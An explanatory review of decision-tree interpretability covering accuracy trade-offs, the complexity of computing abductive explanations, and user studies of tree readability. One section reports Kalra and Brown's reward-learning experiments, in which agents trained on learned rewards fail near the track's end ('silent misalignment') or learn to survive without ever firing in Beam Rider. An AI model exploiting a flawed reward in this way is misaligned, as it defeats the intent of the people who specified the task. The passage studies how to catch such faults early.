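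Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that the photographs are hard to classify partly because there are ten classes. They trained separate trees to recognise one class each, and the AUC ranged from 84.8% for cats to 95.9% for ships. These figures can't be compared directly with the 68% accuracy, because random guessing gives an AUC of 50% but an accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of classes.

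Putting networks inside the tree raises accuracy further. Panda and colleagues tested adaptive neural trees that reached 98.14% accuracy on digits but had only two decision nodes on average. They describe the result as basically two convolutional layers followed by a small network, so these trees are close to ordinary convolutional networks.

Ensembles also improve accuracy on images. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) reports that forests of 50 trees of depth 16, whether hard or soft, classified digits with over 96% accuracy and beat single trees of the same depth. Following one path through each of the 50 trees could mean reading 800 tests.

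### Where a small tree is enough

On some tasks, a small tree is so accurate that no network could do much better. Panda and colleagues trained hard oblique trees with a depth of at most 4 on 14 tables, and a soft tree that follows its greedy path can compute the same functions. A tree of depth 3 classified banknotes as genuine or forged from four measurements with 99.8% accuracy. It has at most seven gates, with 35 numbers in total. For breast cancer, a tree of depth 2 with at most 30 numbers in its gates was 97.2% accurate, so a perfect network would gain less than three points. On two small datasets on acute inflammation, trees of depth 2 were 100% accurate.

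The same approach reached 62.2% accuracy on the 12-class Avila Bible dataset, and 58.6% and 53.5% on the quality of red and white wine. A network would not necessarily do better, because the features may not contain enough information to predict the class. Conventional hard trees scored between 51% and 57% on the wine datasets, so the more flexible oblique tests helped little there.

The oblique tree of depth 4 that earned the full reward in CartPole also does as well as any network can on that task. Small trees do well on tasks where only a few features are informative, or where the answer depends on a few weighted sums of features. Recognising an object from the pixels of a photograph has neither property.

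### Is there a general trade-off?

These results bear on a long-running dispute over whether interpretable models must be less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes accuracy as generally falling as interpretability rises, with decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and deep networks at the accurate end. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily such a trade-off. She argues that accuracy does not usually fall smoothly as interpretability rises when the features are meaningful, and that belief in the trade-off has kept many researchers from trying to build an interpretable model. A later survey by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), points out that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets.

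One version of the trade-off is true by definition. Let F be all the models that someone could train, I the interpretable ones among them, and A(f) the accuracy of model f on new data. Since I is part of F,

max A(f) over I ≤ max A(f) over F

The best interpretable model can therefore match the best model overall but never beat it. With limited data, however, training may not find the best model in F, and a restriction can then improve the result. On the Madelon dataset, for example, a soft-tree ensemble became far more accurate when it was limited to a few features. The main disagreement is about how much accuracy is usually lost by requiring an interpretable model.

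The measured loss in accuracy from using a transparent model on tabular data is often small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black-box model and 0.900 for an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists by only a limited amount on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. The paper also cites public policy research that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

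The dispute is hard to settle because only accuracy has an agreed measure. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that critics of the trade-off blame the lack of an objective measure of interpretability. Explanation length is a partial measure within a single model. By that measure, Frosst and Hinton made a trade-off when they used the most probable leaf instead of the average over all leaves, but they lost almost no accuracy and made explanations far shorter.

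Some of the accuracy loss is also specific to trees, and other interpretable models avoid it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested only interpretable methods, on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. In regression, decision trees of depth 6 or less did clearly worse than explainable boosting machines, which mostly add up one curve per feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. In classification, most of the methods performed about equally well, with no stable ranking. Networks can also be made easier to interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a network for tabular data that beat conventional interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets and matched XGBoost on two.

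The evidence fits Rudin's view better for tabular data than for images. She maintains that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy. The ensemble of five bird-recognition trees partly supports her, although it uses a convolutional network to process the pictures. Single soft trees whose gates work directly on the pixels trail the best network by about one percentage point on digits, five on clothing and 31 on colour photographs.

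## Can the shortest guaranteed explanation be computed?

The explanations counted so far contain what a reader needs to reproduce a model's output. Someone refused a loan may want only the facts about their case that were enough to decide it. An abductive explanation lists such facts. It is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and removing any value from the set would lose that guarantee.

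Let κ(x) be the class that a model gives to input x, and let v be the input to explain. A set S of features guarantees the prediction if

κ(y) = κ(v) for every input y with yᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

S is an abductive explanation if it meets this condition and would stop meeting it after the loss of any one feature.

Marton's credit tree rejects a 22-year-old applicant with no existing loan and a balance of 20,000 after testing the loan, the balance and then the age. Age alone guarantees the rejection, because the tree approves nobody aged 26.5 or under, so the shortest explanation has one feature even though the path has three tests. For an approved applicant, the explanation needs all three features.

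### Tests that a path does not need

Even the best possible tree can have paths that test more features than an explanation needs. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, using a function of m yes-or-no features that returns "yes" if at least one feature is "yes". Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the answer and a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Every correct tree therefore has a path that tests all m features and finds a "yes" only at the last one, even though that feature is a complete explanation by itself.

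Trees trained on real data also test unneeded features. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets using two programs, Interpretable AI, with a maximum depth of 6, and ITI, which usually grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees tested at least one unneeded feature. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of possible inputs, respectively, counting every combination of feature values equally, so the shares among real cases could be quite different.

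Izza and colleagues' conclusion that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations seems too strong for the shallow trees. On the datasets they list, an average of 17% to 45% of the features on those trees' redundant paths were unneeded, usually one or two features on a path of at most six tests. In a deep ITI tree for thyroid disease, by contrast, a path with 40 tests shrank to explanations of five or six features, although part of that reduction may come from tests that repeat a feature.

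Optimal sparse trees, which algorithms build to be accurate and small, are no better at avoiding redundant paths. In four published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had already found a redundant path in a tiny optimal tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the path tests both humidity and outlook, though the overcast outlook alone determines the prediction.

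### Dropping features one at a time

For a hard tree with univariate splits, an abductive explanation is easy to find. A set of features guarantees the prediction if it includes, for every leaf with a different class, at least one feature whose value rules that leaf out.

One of the optimal sparse trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards. A path in it tests five squares and finds an X in the bottom-right and top-right corners, but none in the centre, top-left or bottom-left. Three leaves predict the other class:

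| Conditions for reaching the leaf | Squares that rule it out for this board |
|---|---|
| No X in the centre, top-left or bottom-right | Bottom-right |
| X in the bottom-right, none in the other four | Top-right |
| X in the top-left, none in the centre, bottom-left or top-right | Top-left, top-right |

The explanation must include the bottom-right and top-right squares, and together they rule out all three leaves. Five features have become two.

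The general algorithm starts with all the features on the path and removes each in turn, putting it back if a leaf with another class becomes reachable. Each attempt takes one pass through the tree, so the total time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. Removing the redundancy from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

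The right-hand column of the table also shows that removing the X from either the bottom-right or the top-right corner is enough to change the prediction. A smallest set of changes like this is called a contrastive explanation. A hard tree has at most one for each leaf with a different class, so an algorithm can list them all quickly. The number of abductive explanations, however, can grow exponentially.

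An explanation from which nothing can be dropped may still not be the shortest. Suppose a tree rejects anyone who has a loan, and also anyone who has both a low balance and no job, and an applicant meets all three conditions. If the algorithm tries to drop the loan first, it succeeds and is left with the low balance and the lack of a job, both of which it must keep. If it drops the low balance first, it ends with the loan alone.

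The shortest guaranteed explanation is the smallest set of features whose values rule out every leaf with a different class. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding it is NP-hard even for ordinary decision trees, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every tree. The difficulty matters only when there are many features to choose from. With eight features on a path, a computer can try all 256 subsets.

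### Trees, perceptrons and networks

Barceló and colleagues use such results to compare decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no features. Their decision diagrams generalise hard univariate trees by letting branches merge, though no path may test the same feature twice. A perceptron compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so it is a hard oblique tree with a single test.

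| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Can at most k features guarantee the prediction? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this set of features guarantee the prediction? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

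A query is in P if an algorithm can answer it in time bounded by some power of the model's size. For an NP-complete query, a "yes" is easy to verify given the right example, but finding that example may take exponential time. For a coNP-complete query, a "no" is easy to verify in the same way, since a single counterexample shows that a set of features doesn't guarantee the prediction. Σ₂ᵖ-complete queries are believed to be harder than both, and the answer to a #P-complete query is the number of solutions.

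In this framework, one kind of model is "more interpretable" than another for a given query if the query falls in an easier complexity class for that model. Decision diagrams are more interpretable than networks on all four queries. Whether diagrams are more interpretable than perceptrons depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for a perceptron, because an algorithm can rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction and add them in that order until the set is sufficient. Counting is hard for a perceptron, although good approximations are easy to compute.

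"Harder to explain" thus means that the worst-case computing time grows faster, which has little to do with what a person can understand. A perceptron with 784 unrelated weights does well in the table, yet few people could say what pattern it detects. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as a study of how a formal notion correlates with popular beliefs about interpretability.

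The comparison also measures time against model size, which can favour trees unfairly. To compute the parity of 30 bits, a univariate tree needs over a billion leaves, while a network needs only 30 hidden ReLU units. An algorithm that is fast relative to the tree's size still has to go through all those leaves. A decision diagram avoids this problem because it needs only 59 tests. The table also shows worst cases, which are a poor guide to typical models, so many trained networks may be easier to analyse than it suggests.

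### Tests on several features

In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study hard trees whose tests involve several features at once. Removing features one at a time still works if there is a quick way to check whether a leaf remains reachable. An algorithm can check each feature separately when splits are univariate, but with tests on several features it has to find values for the free features that satisfy every condition on the path together.

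Finding the shortest guaranteed explanation is NP-hard in general. For any list of conditions, we can build a tree that tests them in order, predicting 1 as soon as one fails and 0 if they all hold. With no features fixed, a prediction of 1 is guaranteed only if no input satisfies the whole list. A fast method for checking explanations would therefore also quickly determine whether any such list can be satisfied.

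Some families of tests keep the problem polynomial, provided that the whole tree stays within one family:

| Features | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Any test on two features | Exactly one of a and b holds |
| Yes-or-no | Parity | An odd number of a, b, c and d hold |
| Yes-or-no | "If all of these, then that" | If a and b hold, so does c |
| Ordered, finitely many values | Any logical combination of two thresholds | Age under 30 or balance below 5,000 |
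| Whole numbers | A limit on the sum or difference of two features | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3 |
| Real numbers | Linear inequalities | 2x₁ − 0.7x₂ + x₃ ≤ 4 |

For yes-or-no features, Carbonnel and colleagues identify all four families that work: slightly broader versions of the first and third rows, a mirror image of the third, and parity. Assuming that P and NP differ, the problem is NP-hard for any finite set of tests that includes the negation of each of its members and does not fit into one of these families. Three of the researchers published that result in 2023, and the 2026 paper extends it to ordered features with three or more values, where parity tests on three or more features no longer work.

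They also trained trees on 47 datasets to see whether the richer tests are useful. Trees of depth 5 with tests on up to two features averaged 17.3 nodes and 86.1% accuracy, while univariate trees of depth 7 averaged 52.4 nodes and 85.2%. Explanations were about the same length (3.17 and 3.29 features, respectively) because the researchers had chosen the depths to make them so. The benefit of the richer tests is a smaller tree, which helps someone who wants to read all of it.

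### Oblique tests on real and yes-or-no features

Each path of a hard oblique tree, or of a soft tree that follows its greedy path, is a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, which the bridge researchers used for pruning, can therefore check in polynomial time whether a leaf remains reachable, if the features are real numbers. Finding one abductive explanation for a tree of depth 8 with 784 pixels could take up to about 200,000 such checks, one for each pair of a pixel and a leaf that predicts another class.

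Carbonnel and colleagues warn that this result "depends critically on the assumption that all features are real-valued". A tree with two tests shows why. Let

s = 12x₁ + 19x₂ + 25x₃ + 34x₄

and suppose the tree predicts B if s is between 49.5 and 50.5, and A otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), s is 90 and the prediction is A.

If each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, fixing x₃ and x₄ at 1 guarantees A, because s is then at least 59. If either one is left free, s could be 50. The set {x₃, x₄} is therefore an abductive explanation. The set {x₁, x₂, x₃} is another, because it keeps s at 56 or more and none of its features can be dropped.

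If each feature must be 0 or 1, s has only 16 possible values, and the nearest to 50 are 46 and 53. The tree can therefore never predict B, so the abductive explanation is the empty set. To find this, an algorithm must show that no subset of the four weights sums to 50. For longer lists of weights, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A single oblique test on yes-or-no features is easy to explain, as the perceptron column shows, but two tests can be hard to explain if the weights are large.

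The shortest guaranteed explanation can be hard to compute for trees with many tests, even when all the weights are 1. According to Carbonnel and colleagues, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if a tree combines tests on two features with tests of whether at least two out of three conditions hold. Allowing tests of whether at least two out of four conditions hold makes it NP-hard.

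Linear programming is still useful for yes-or-no features. If no real numbers satisfy the inequalities, no zeros and ones do either, so an explanation found this way is always valid. It may be longer than necessary, as {x₃, x₄} is here.

### When the prediction averages over leaves

With an averaged output, no leaf decides the class by itself, and ruling out leaves one at a time proves nothing. A set S guarantees class a over class b only if

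Σ P(ℓ | y) · [Q(a | ℓ) − Q(b | ℓ)] > 0, summed over all leaves ℓ

for every input y that agrees with v on S.

The change can lengthen an explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose the gates in the depth-2 example test feature 1 at the root, feature 2 on the left and feature 3 on the right. The greedy path and the average both predict B. Feature 1 is a complete explanation for the greedy path, because it sends the input right, where both leaves favour B. It isn't enough for the average, because other values of features 2 and 3 could shift probability towards leaves 1 and 4 and raise the probability of A to almost 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Fixing feature 3 as well keeps the probability of A below 0.486, so the explanation is {1, 3}.

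Averaging also makes explanations harder to compute in general. The argument for this is an inference from standard complexity theory, not a theorem from the papers above. It starts from a list of m clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₅". Deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true is 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. Now build a soft tree as follows:

1. Gates with zero weights at the top divide every input evenly among 2m − 1 branches.
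2. In each of m branches, up to three sharp single-feature gates check one clause. They lead to a leaf for B if the clause is true and to a leaf for A if it is false.
3. The other m − 1 branches are leaves that always give A.

With three clauses, the tree has five branches. B gets about 0.6 if all three clauses are true and about 0.4 if only two are, so the tree can predict B only if some choice of values makes all three true. Checking whether A is guaranteed with no features fixed therefore amounts to solving 3-SAT.

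Every gate in this tree uses at most one feature, which would make a tree with hard splits easy to explain. Real-valued features do not make the problem easier. If each feature has the same gate wherever it appears, the averaged output changes linearly with that gate's value, so intermediate values cannot give B more than the best extreme values do. The top of the tree combines the votes of small trees, so the same argument applies to ensembles. For the query "does this set of features guarantee the prediction?", averaged soft trees therefore belong with multilayer networks on the hard side of the table.

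Some averaged trees are still easy. With a single gate, the predicted class depends on one weighted sum, as in a perceptron. If no feature appears in more than one gate, a calculation from the leaves upwards gives the exact answer for two classes. It finds the highest probability that each subtree could assign to the rival class. If a gate's feature is free, the calculation takes the higher of the two branches' values. If the feature is fixed, it averages the two values, weighted by the known proportions. In the example, this gives the 0.486 for A.

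When gates share features, the same calculation treats the gates as if they could vary independently, so it may overestimate the rival class's score. Any explanation it accepts still guarantees the prediction, but may include features that a slower, exact method would drop.

When a soft decision tree samples its path through sigmoid gates, no set of feature values guarantees a class unless every leaf predicts it. Otherwise, an explanation can guarantee only a minimum probability for the class.

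## What do people learn from reading a tree?

An algorithm can check that an explanation guarantees a prediction, but we need evidence from readers to know whether anyone understands the explanation. For soft trees, much of that evidence consists of researchers' descriptions of their own trees. These descriptions can be plausible but wrong, so it matters whether anyone used them to make a prediction and then checked the result.

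### Readings of trained soft trees

Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree on Connect Four positions and drew the root's weights as a picture of the board. They concluded that games fall into two types, one with pieces at the edges and one with pieces in the centre. They also argued that separating the two types at the root helped the tree because they progress so differently.

The weights can show which positions the root separates, but they can't confirm the claim about how Connect Four games progress, and Frosst and Hinton report no test of it. They could have compared how edge games and centre games progress, or retrained the tree from different starting weights to see whether the same split appeared again. The balance penalty, which is strongest at the root, could also explain the split.

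Frosst and Hinton's reading of a digit tree is more modest and easier to believe. One gate just above the leaves receives mainly 3s and 8s, and its largest weights cover the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Erasing those strokes from pictures of 8s should make the gate route them as 3s. They don't report trying this, but anyone with the weights could calculate the result.

Shamir drew a soft tree trained on records of heart failure patients. The diagram lists the features with the largest weights at each gate, the split probabilities, and the values at the leaves. Shamir writes that these can provide insights into the data and the classifier's reasoning, but names none, so there is nothing to test. The tree also misses some of the pattern in these data. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for logistic regression and 0.92 for a random forest.

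### Looking for faults in a learned reward

A more demanding use of a tree is to find a fault before it causes harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and a model learns a reward function that agrees with their choices. An agent then learns to maximize that reward. The reward function is usually a neural network, so a fault in it may go unnoticed until the agent misbehaves. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) used soft trees instead and read them to look for faults.

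Each leaf of such a tree stores a reward, and the tree averages these rewards using the path probabilities. The total reward R of an attempt is the sum over all its moments. Training adjusts the tree to fit the recorded choices, using the formula

P(attempt j is preferred to attempt i) = σ(Rⱼ − Rᵢ)

If one attempt earns 2 more than another, for example, the model expects people to prefer it 88% of the time.

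The first task was CartPole. A program with access to the true reward compared attempts in place of people. This reward was one point for each step in which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. The attempts came from an agent that moved at random, so the pole usually fell before the cart had gone far. Kalra and Brown used these comparisons to train a tree with three gates, and drew each gate as a map of the cart's position and the pole's angle. The maps showed that the tree rewarded small angles but had learned no clear limit on the cart's position.

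This reading led to the testable prediction that an agent trained on the tree's reward would do well from the usual starting point and badly near the end of the track. The table gives the average true reward out of 200.

| Reward used to train the agent | Usual start | Start near the end of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
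| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The prediction was right. Kalra and Brown call this kind of fault "silent misalignment" because the agent's normal behaviour gives no sign of it. They argue that they could find the fault in the tree before training any agent, but had to train one to find it in the network. This comparison is unfair, because anyone could plot a network's reward over the same two features and look for the same missing limit. Kalra and Brown also knew their data were biased in this way, so they knew where to look.

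### From digits to video games

In the next task, an agent moved around a grid in which every square contained a handwritten digit, and the digit was the reward for being there. For the digits 0 to 3, Kalra and Brown again used three gates. They switched pixels on and off one at a time to see how each affected the routing. In the resulting maps, the root sends 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right, and the two lower gates separate each pair. Sorting example images by routing probability gave a slightly different result for the same gates, with some 2s also going right.

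For all ten digits, Kalra and Brown used a tree of depth 4. Agents trained on its averaged reward earned 97.3% of the best possible return, compared with 97.7% for agents trained on a network's reward. But now that the tree had 15 gates instead of 3, even Kalra and Brown, who had built it, found it hard to tell exactly how it routed the digits.

The last two tasks were the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider, and each of the tree's three gates used a convolutional filter. To read a gate, Kalra and Brown compared the frames it was most and least likely to send left. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the tree seemed to reward screens with many missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits one. In Beam Rider, one gate gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and none when the ship had just exploded in a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when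 the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to associate the flash with low reward.

Agents trained on the Beam Rider trees moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. This fits that reading of the trees, but agents trained on a neural network's reward behaved the same way, so the behaviour may have another cause. Two frames from a video game differ in many ways, so a reader can easily pick out the wrong difference. Removing the flash from a frame and recalculating the reward would be a much better test.

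### Rewards from one leaf

Kalra and Brown also compared the averaged reward with the reward from the most probable leaf, which is easier to trace. On the digit grids, using the single leaf lowered the agents' return from 98.1% to 95.3% of the maximum with four digits, and from 97.3% to 92.9% with ten. The leaves of these trees could store any reward within a range. Trees whose leaves were limited to a fixed list of rewards did equally well with either method but reached only 72% and 80%.

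The video games gave less consistent results. The table shows the agents' average scores, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Some trees had a balance penalty like Frosst and Hinton's.

| Reward used to train the agent | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without penalty, average | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| Tree without penalty, most probable leaf | 16.6 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, average | 29.3 | 30.2 |
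| Tree with penalty, most probable leaf | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| Neural network | 48.9 | 254.9 |

Averaging the reward across leaves worked better than using the most probable leaf's reward in three of the four comparisons, and the network beat every tree. Kalra and Brown suspect that a single leaf gives the agent too little feedback. Suppose a gate leads to one leaf with a reward of 0.9 and another with 0.1. If the agent's actions raise the probability of the better leaf from 0.55 to 0.75, the averaged reward rises from 0.54 to 0.70, but the most probable leaf's reward stays at 0.9 and so doesn't reflect the agent's progress.

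Kalra and Brown conclude that there is a trade-off between training a tree well and keeping it easy to read. Their study shows that experts can find real faults in very small soft trees, at least when they have some idea of what to look for, but it doesn't show what other people would find.

### Can people follow a hard tree?

Controlled experiments have mostly used hard trees that test one feature at a time. In the largest, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gave 1,000 people a hard tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. The data were artificial, with two to five unnamed features, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants first worked out each model's yes-or-no output for one input, then its output after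 a small change to that input. For the regression and the network, a form took them through the first calculation step by step.

| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

The tree was clearly the easiest to follow, but these scores overstate how many participants followed each model, because a guess is right half of the time. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, about 54% followed the tree, 27% the regression and 20% the network. On that assumption, nearly half of the participants couldn't follow the tree, which many researchers regard as inherently transparent.

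*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports a much smaller study of trees that began as soft trees. The researchers trained policies for CartPole and hardened them by keeping one feature per gate. Fifteen people then predicted the actions of a hard tree, a rule list and a network in five situations each. The simplified network had no activation functions, and its weights were reduced to two values to keep the arithmetic manageable.

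Participants rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished sooner with them. Both effects were large. The type of model accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings once differences between participants are removed (F(2, 28) = 19.12). Ranking the models by completion time gives a similar order for most participants (Kendall's W = 0.87, where 1 means the same order for everyone). But Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, so the study doesn't show whether people predicted the tree's actions more accurately.

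The participants read the hardened tree, which can perform much worse than the soft tree it came from. In CartPole the two were nearly equal, with the hard tree earning 499.5 points and the soft one 500. In LunarLander, hardening lowered the average reward from 97.9 to −88, so anyone reading the hard tree would be studying a policy that no longer works.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured accuracy in an online survey. 34 people calculated the acceleration and lane changes of a simulated car from a hard tree, a written version of the same tree and a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and more positive about it (p < 0.001). People did about as well with the written version as with the diagram, which suggests that the short list of conditions helps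 more than the drawing. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, possibly because they grew tired or because the first questions were easier.

People can also prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or a text. Predictions from the tree scored about 1.3 points higher on average than predictions from the text, but participants rated the more polished of two texts as more useful than the tree. People with little experience of computer science scored about 2.2 points higher with the polished text than with the tree. A tree may therefore suit the engineers who build a system better than the people it affects.

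### Tracing a path without learning anything

A reader can follow every test in a tree correctly and still learn nothing about the task. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man into a hard tree and asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers from a convolutional network. According to a language model's explanation of one decision, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation is accurate, but a reader can't learn anything from it about ghosts or pellets.

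The study had no other model for comparison, so it can't show that the tree helped. The printed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree first tests feature 13, so the participants may have seen a different tree. The published tree is also cut to a depth of three to make it legible, while Qian and colleagues measured the performance of the full tree. A person who traces the short version correctly may still get the full tree's action wrong.

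### What about soft trees?

There appears to be no controlled study in which people read a soft tree with an averaged output. The results for hard trees don't apply to soft trees, because participants in those studies could follow one path and ignore the rest.

Slack and colleagues' results for logistic regression are closer to the soft tree case, since a logistic regression is a soft tree with a single oblique gate. With at most five features and a form to guide them, people gave the right answer 64% of the time. An averaged soft tree of depth 3 requires seven such calculations, and the reader then has to multiply the results along eight paths and add everything up. People are unlikely to do better on this than on one gate. Following the greedy path takes less work, because it has only three gates and the reader only has to know whether the weighted sum at each one is positive.

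ProtoTree, the bird-recognition model of Nauta and colleagues, is the only soft tree that researchers have tested on people. In pilot studies for *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that the tree, with 511 gates and up to ten steps per decision, overwhelmed participants. In the main experiment, they showed fifty people the model's decisions up to the last two gates on a path. The participants then judged whether the prototype at each of those two gates was in the picture, and their answers led them to one of four species.

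Participants chose the right species 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If both gates were equally hard, they chose correctly about 58% of the time at each gate, compared with 50% for guessing. They had trouble with the tests at the gates rather than with the tree format, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree. Their ratings of how similar two image patches looked correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores.

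In a separate task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 66.0% of ProtoTree's correct predictions and 62.8% of its wrong ones. The explanations made people trust the model but hardly helped them notice its mistakes. Three other methods for explaining image classifiers had the same problem.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these experiments. It argues that people are unreliable when rating a vague quality on a fine scale, and that Kim and colleagues didn't follow the model's real process because they hid its similarity values. The first objection weakens the correlation of 0.06, which depends on such ratings, but not the 33.8%, which comes from simple judgements of present or absent. The second also weakens the 33.8% somewhat, because people might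 have done better if they had seen the similarity value for each patch.

### Are large trees interpretable at all?

Kim and colleagues had to make the tree smaller before anyone could use it. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes a tree's global complexity, which grows with its number of leaves, from the local complexity of a single path.

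The case for large trees is that local complexity stays low, since a balanced hard tree with 1,024 leaves has only ten tests on each path. Marton relies on this when he calls trees inherently transparent because people can trace how they reach each decision. This may be all many readers want. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how members of the public respond to different explanations, a participant looking at a tree for house prices only wanted it to "indicate my own position". Several participants thought even a tree with two features and two layers was unnecessary on the first screen.

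One argument against the readability of trees is that some questions can't be answered from a single path. An auditor may want to know whether a bank's model ever treats two applicants differently because of their age. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, age could appear on any path, so the auditor has to search all of them, and nobody can keep that many rules in mind. Even a single path can be too long to understand. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions, and finds that trees with a maximum depth of 20 produce explanations well above it.

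Experiments on tree size support parts of both arguments. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about classification trees. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring comprehensibility by a weighted sum of the leaves' depths, instead of by size alone. The finding about depth supports the defenders of large trees as long as the question is about one shallow leaf, but questions about the whole tree always involve its deepest leaves.

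Slack and colleagues counted the elementary operations needed to run each model and also found that people became slower and less accurate as the count rose. In their hard trees, a path with 5 tests takes 17 operations and one with 10 tests takes 32. The effect of path length is therefore gradual. Neither experiment tested whether people can hold a large tree in mind, so the critics' main claim rests on common sense and on observations such as Kim and colleagues' pilot studies.

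The defence of large trees is convincing for someone checking one decision of a hard tree, but not for someone who has to approve the whole model. It doesn't apply to a soft tree with an averaged output.

A tree can be made too small to be informative. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that imitate networks trained to classify mushrooms. One tests only whether the mushroom has an odour, which is easy to remember but reveals little about the network. The other has an average path of 6.1 tests and shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction.

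Another remedy is to make each test more complex so that the tree needs fewer leaves. *Literati* (2026) presents an algorithm for trees whose tests can go beyond a single threshold. On a dataset about rice, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. It is still unknown whether people find 20 leaves with harder tests easier to read than 40 with simple ones. The ProtoTree results give reason for doubt, because people understood the tree but failed at the individual tests in it.

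## Does a soft tree explain more than tools that study a network directly?

A person can understand how a soft tree works without learning anything about a neural network. Whether they learn about the network depends on whether the tree has replaced it or only imitates it.

### Replacement and imitation

Frosst and Hinton replace the teacher network with their digit tree, so only the tree needs explaining. Other researchers keep the network in use and explain it with a tree trained on its outputs. Such a tree explains the network only to the extent of its fidelity, which is how often the two give the same output.

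A soft tree can agree with a network on most inputs without reproducing any of the network's mistakes. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree made 324 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, and its teacher network made 79. The two must therefore disagree on between 245 and 403 digits, which puts the tree's fidelity, the share of digits on which they agree, between 96.0% and 97.6%. The tree repeats all of the network's mistakes at the top of that range but none at the bottom, where it wouldn't help explain why the network goes wrong.

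Rudin warns that an imitation may rely on different features from the original model, and this can happen even when the two models agree on every known case. Suppose the applicants in a bank's records who already have a loan are exactly those with a balance below 5,000. A network that rejects people for having a loan and a tree that rejects them for having a low balance will agree on every record, but they will disagree about a new applicant who has both a loan and a balance above 5,000.

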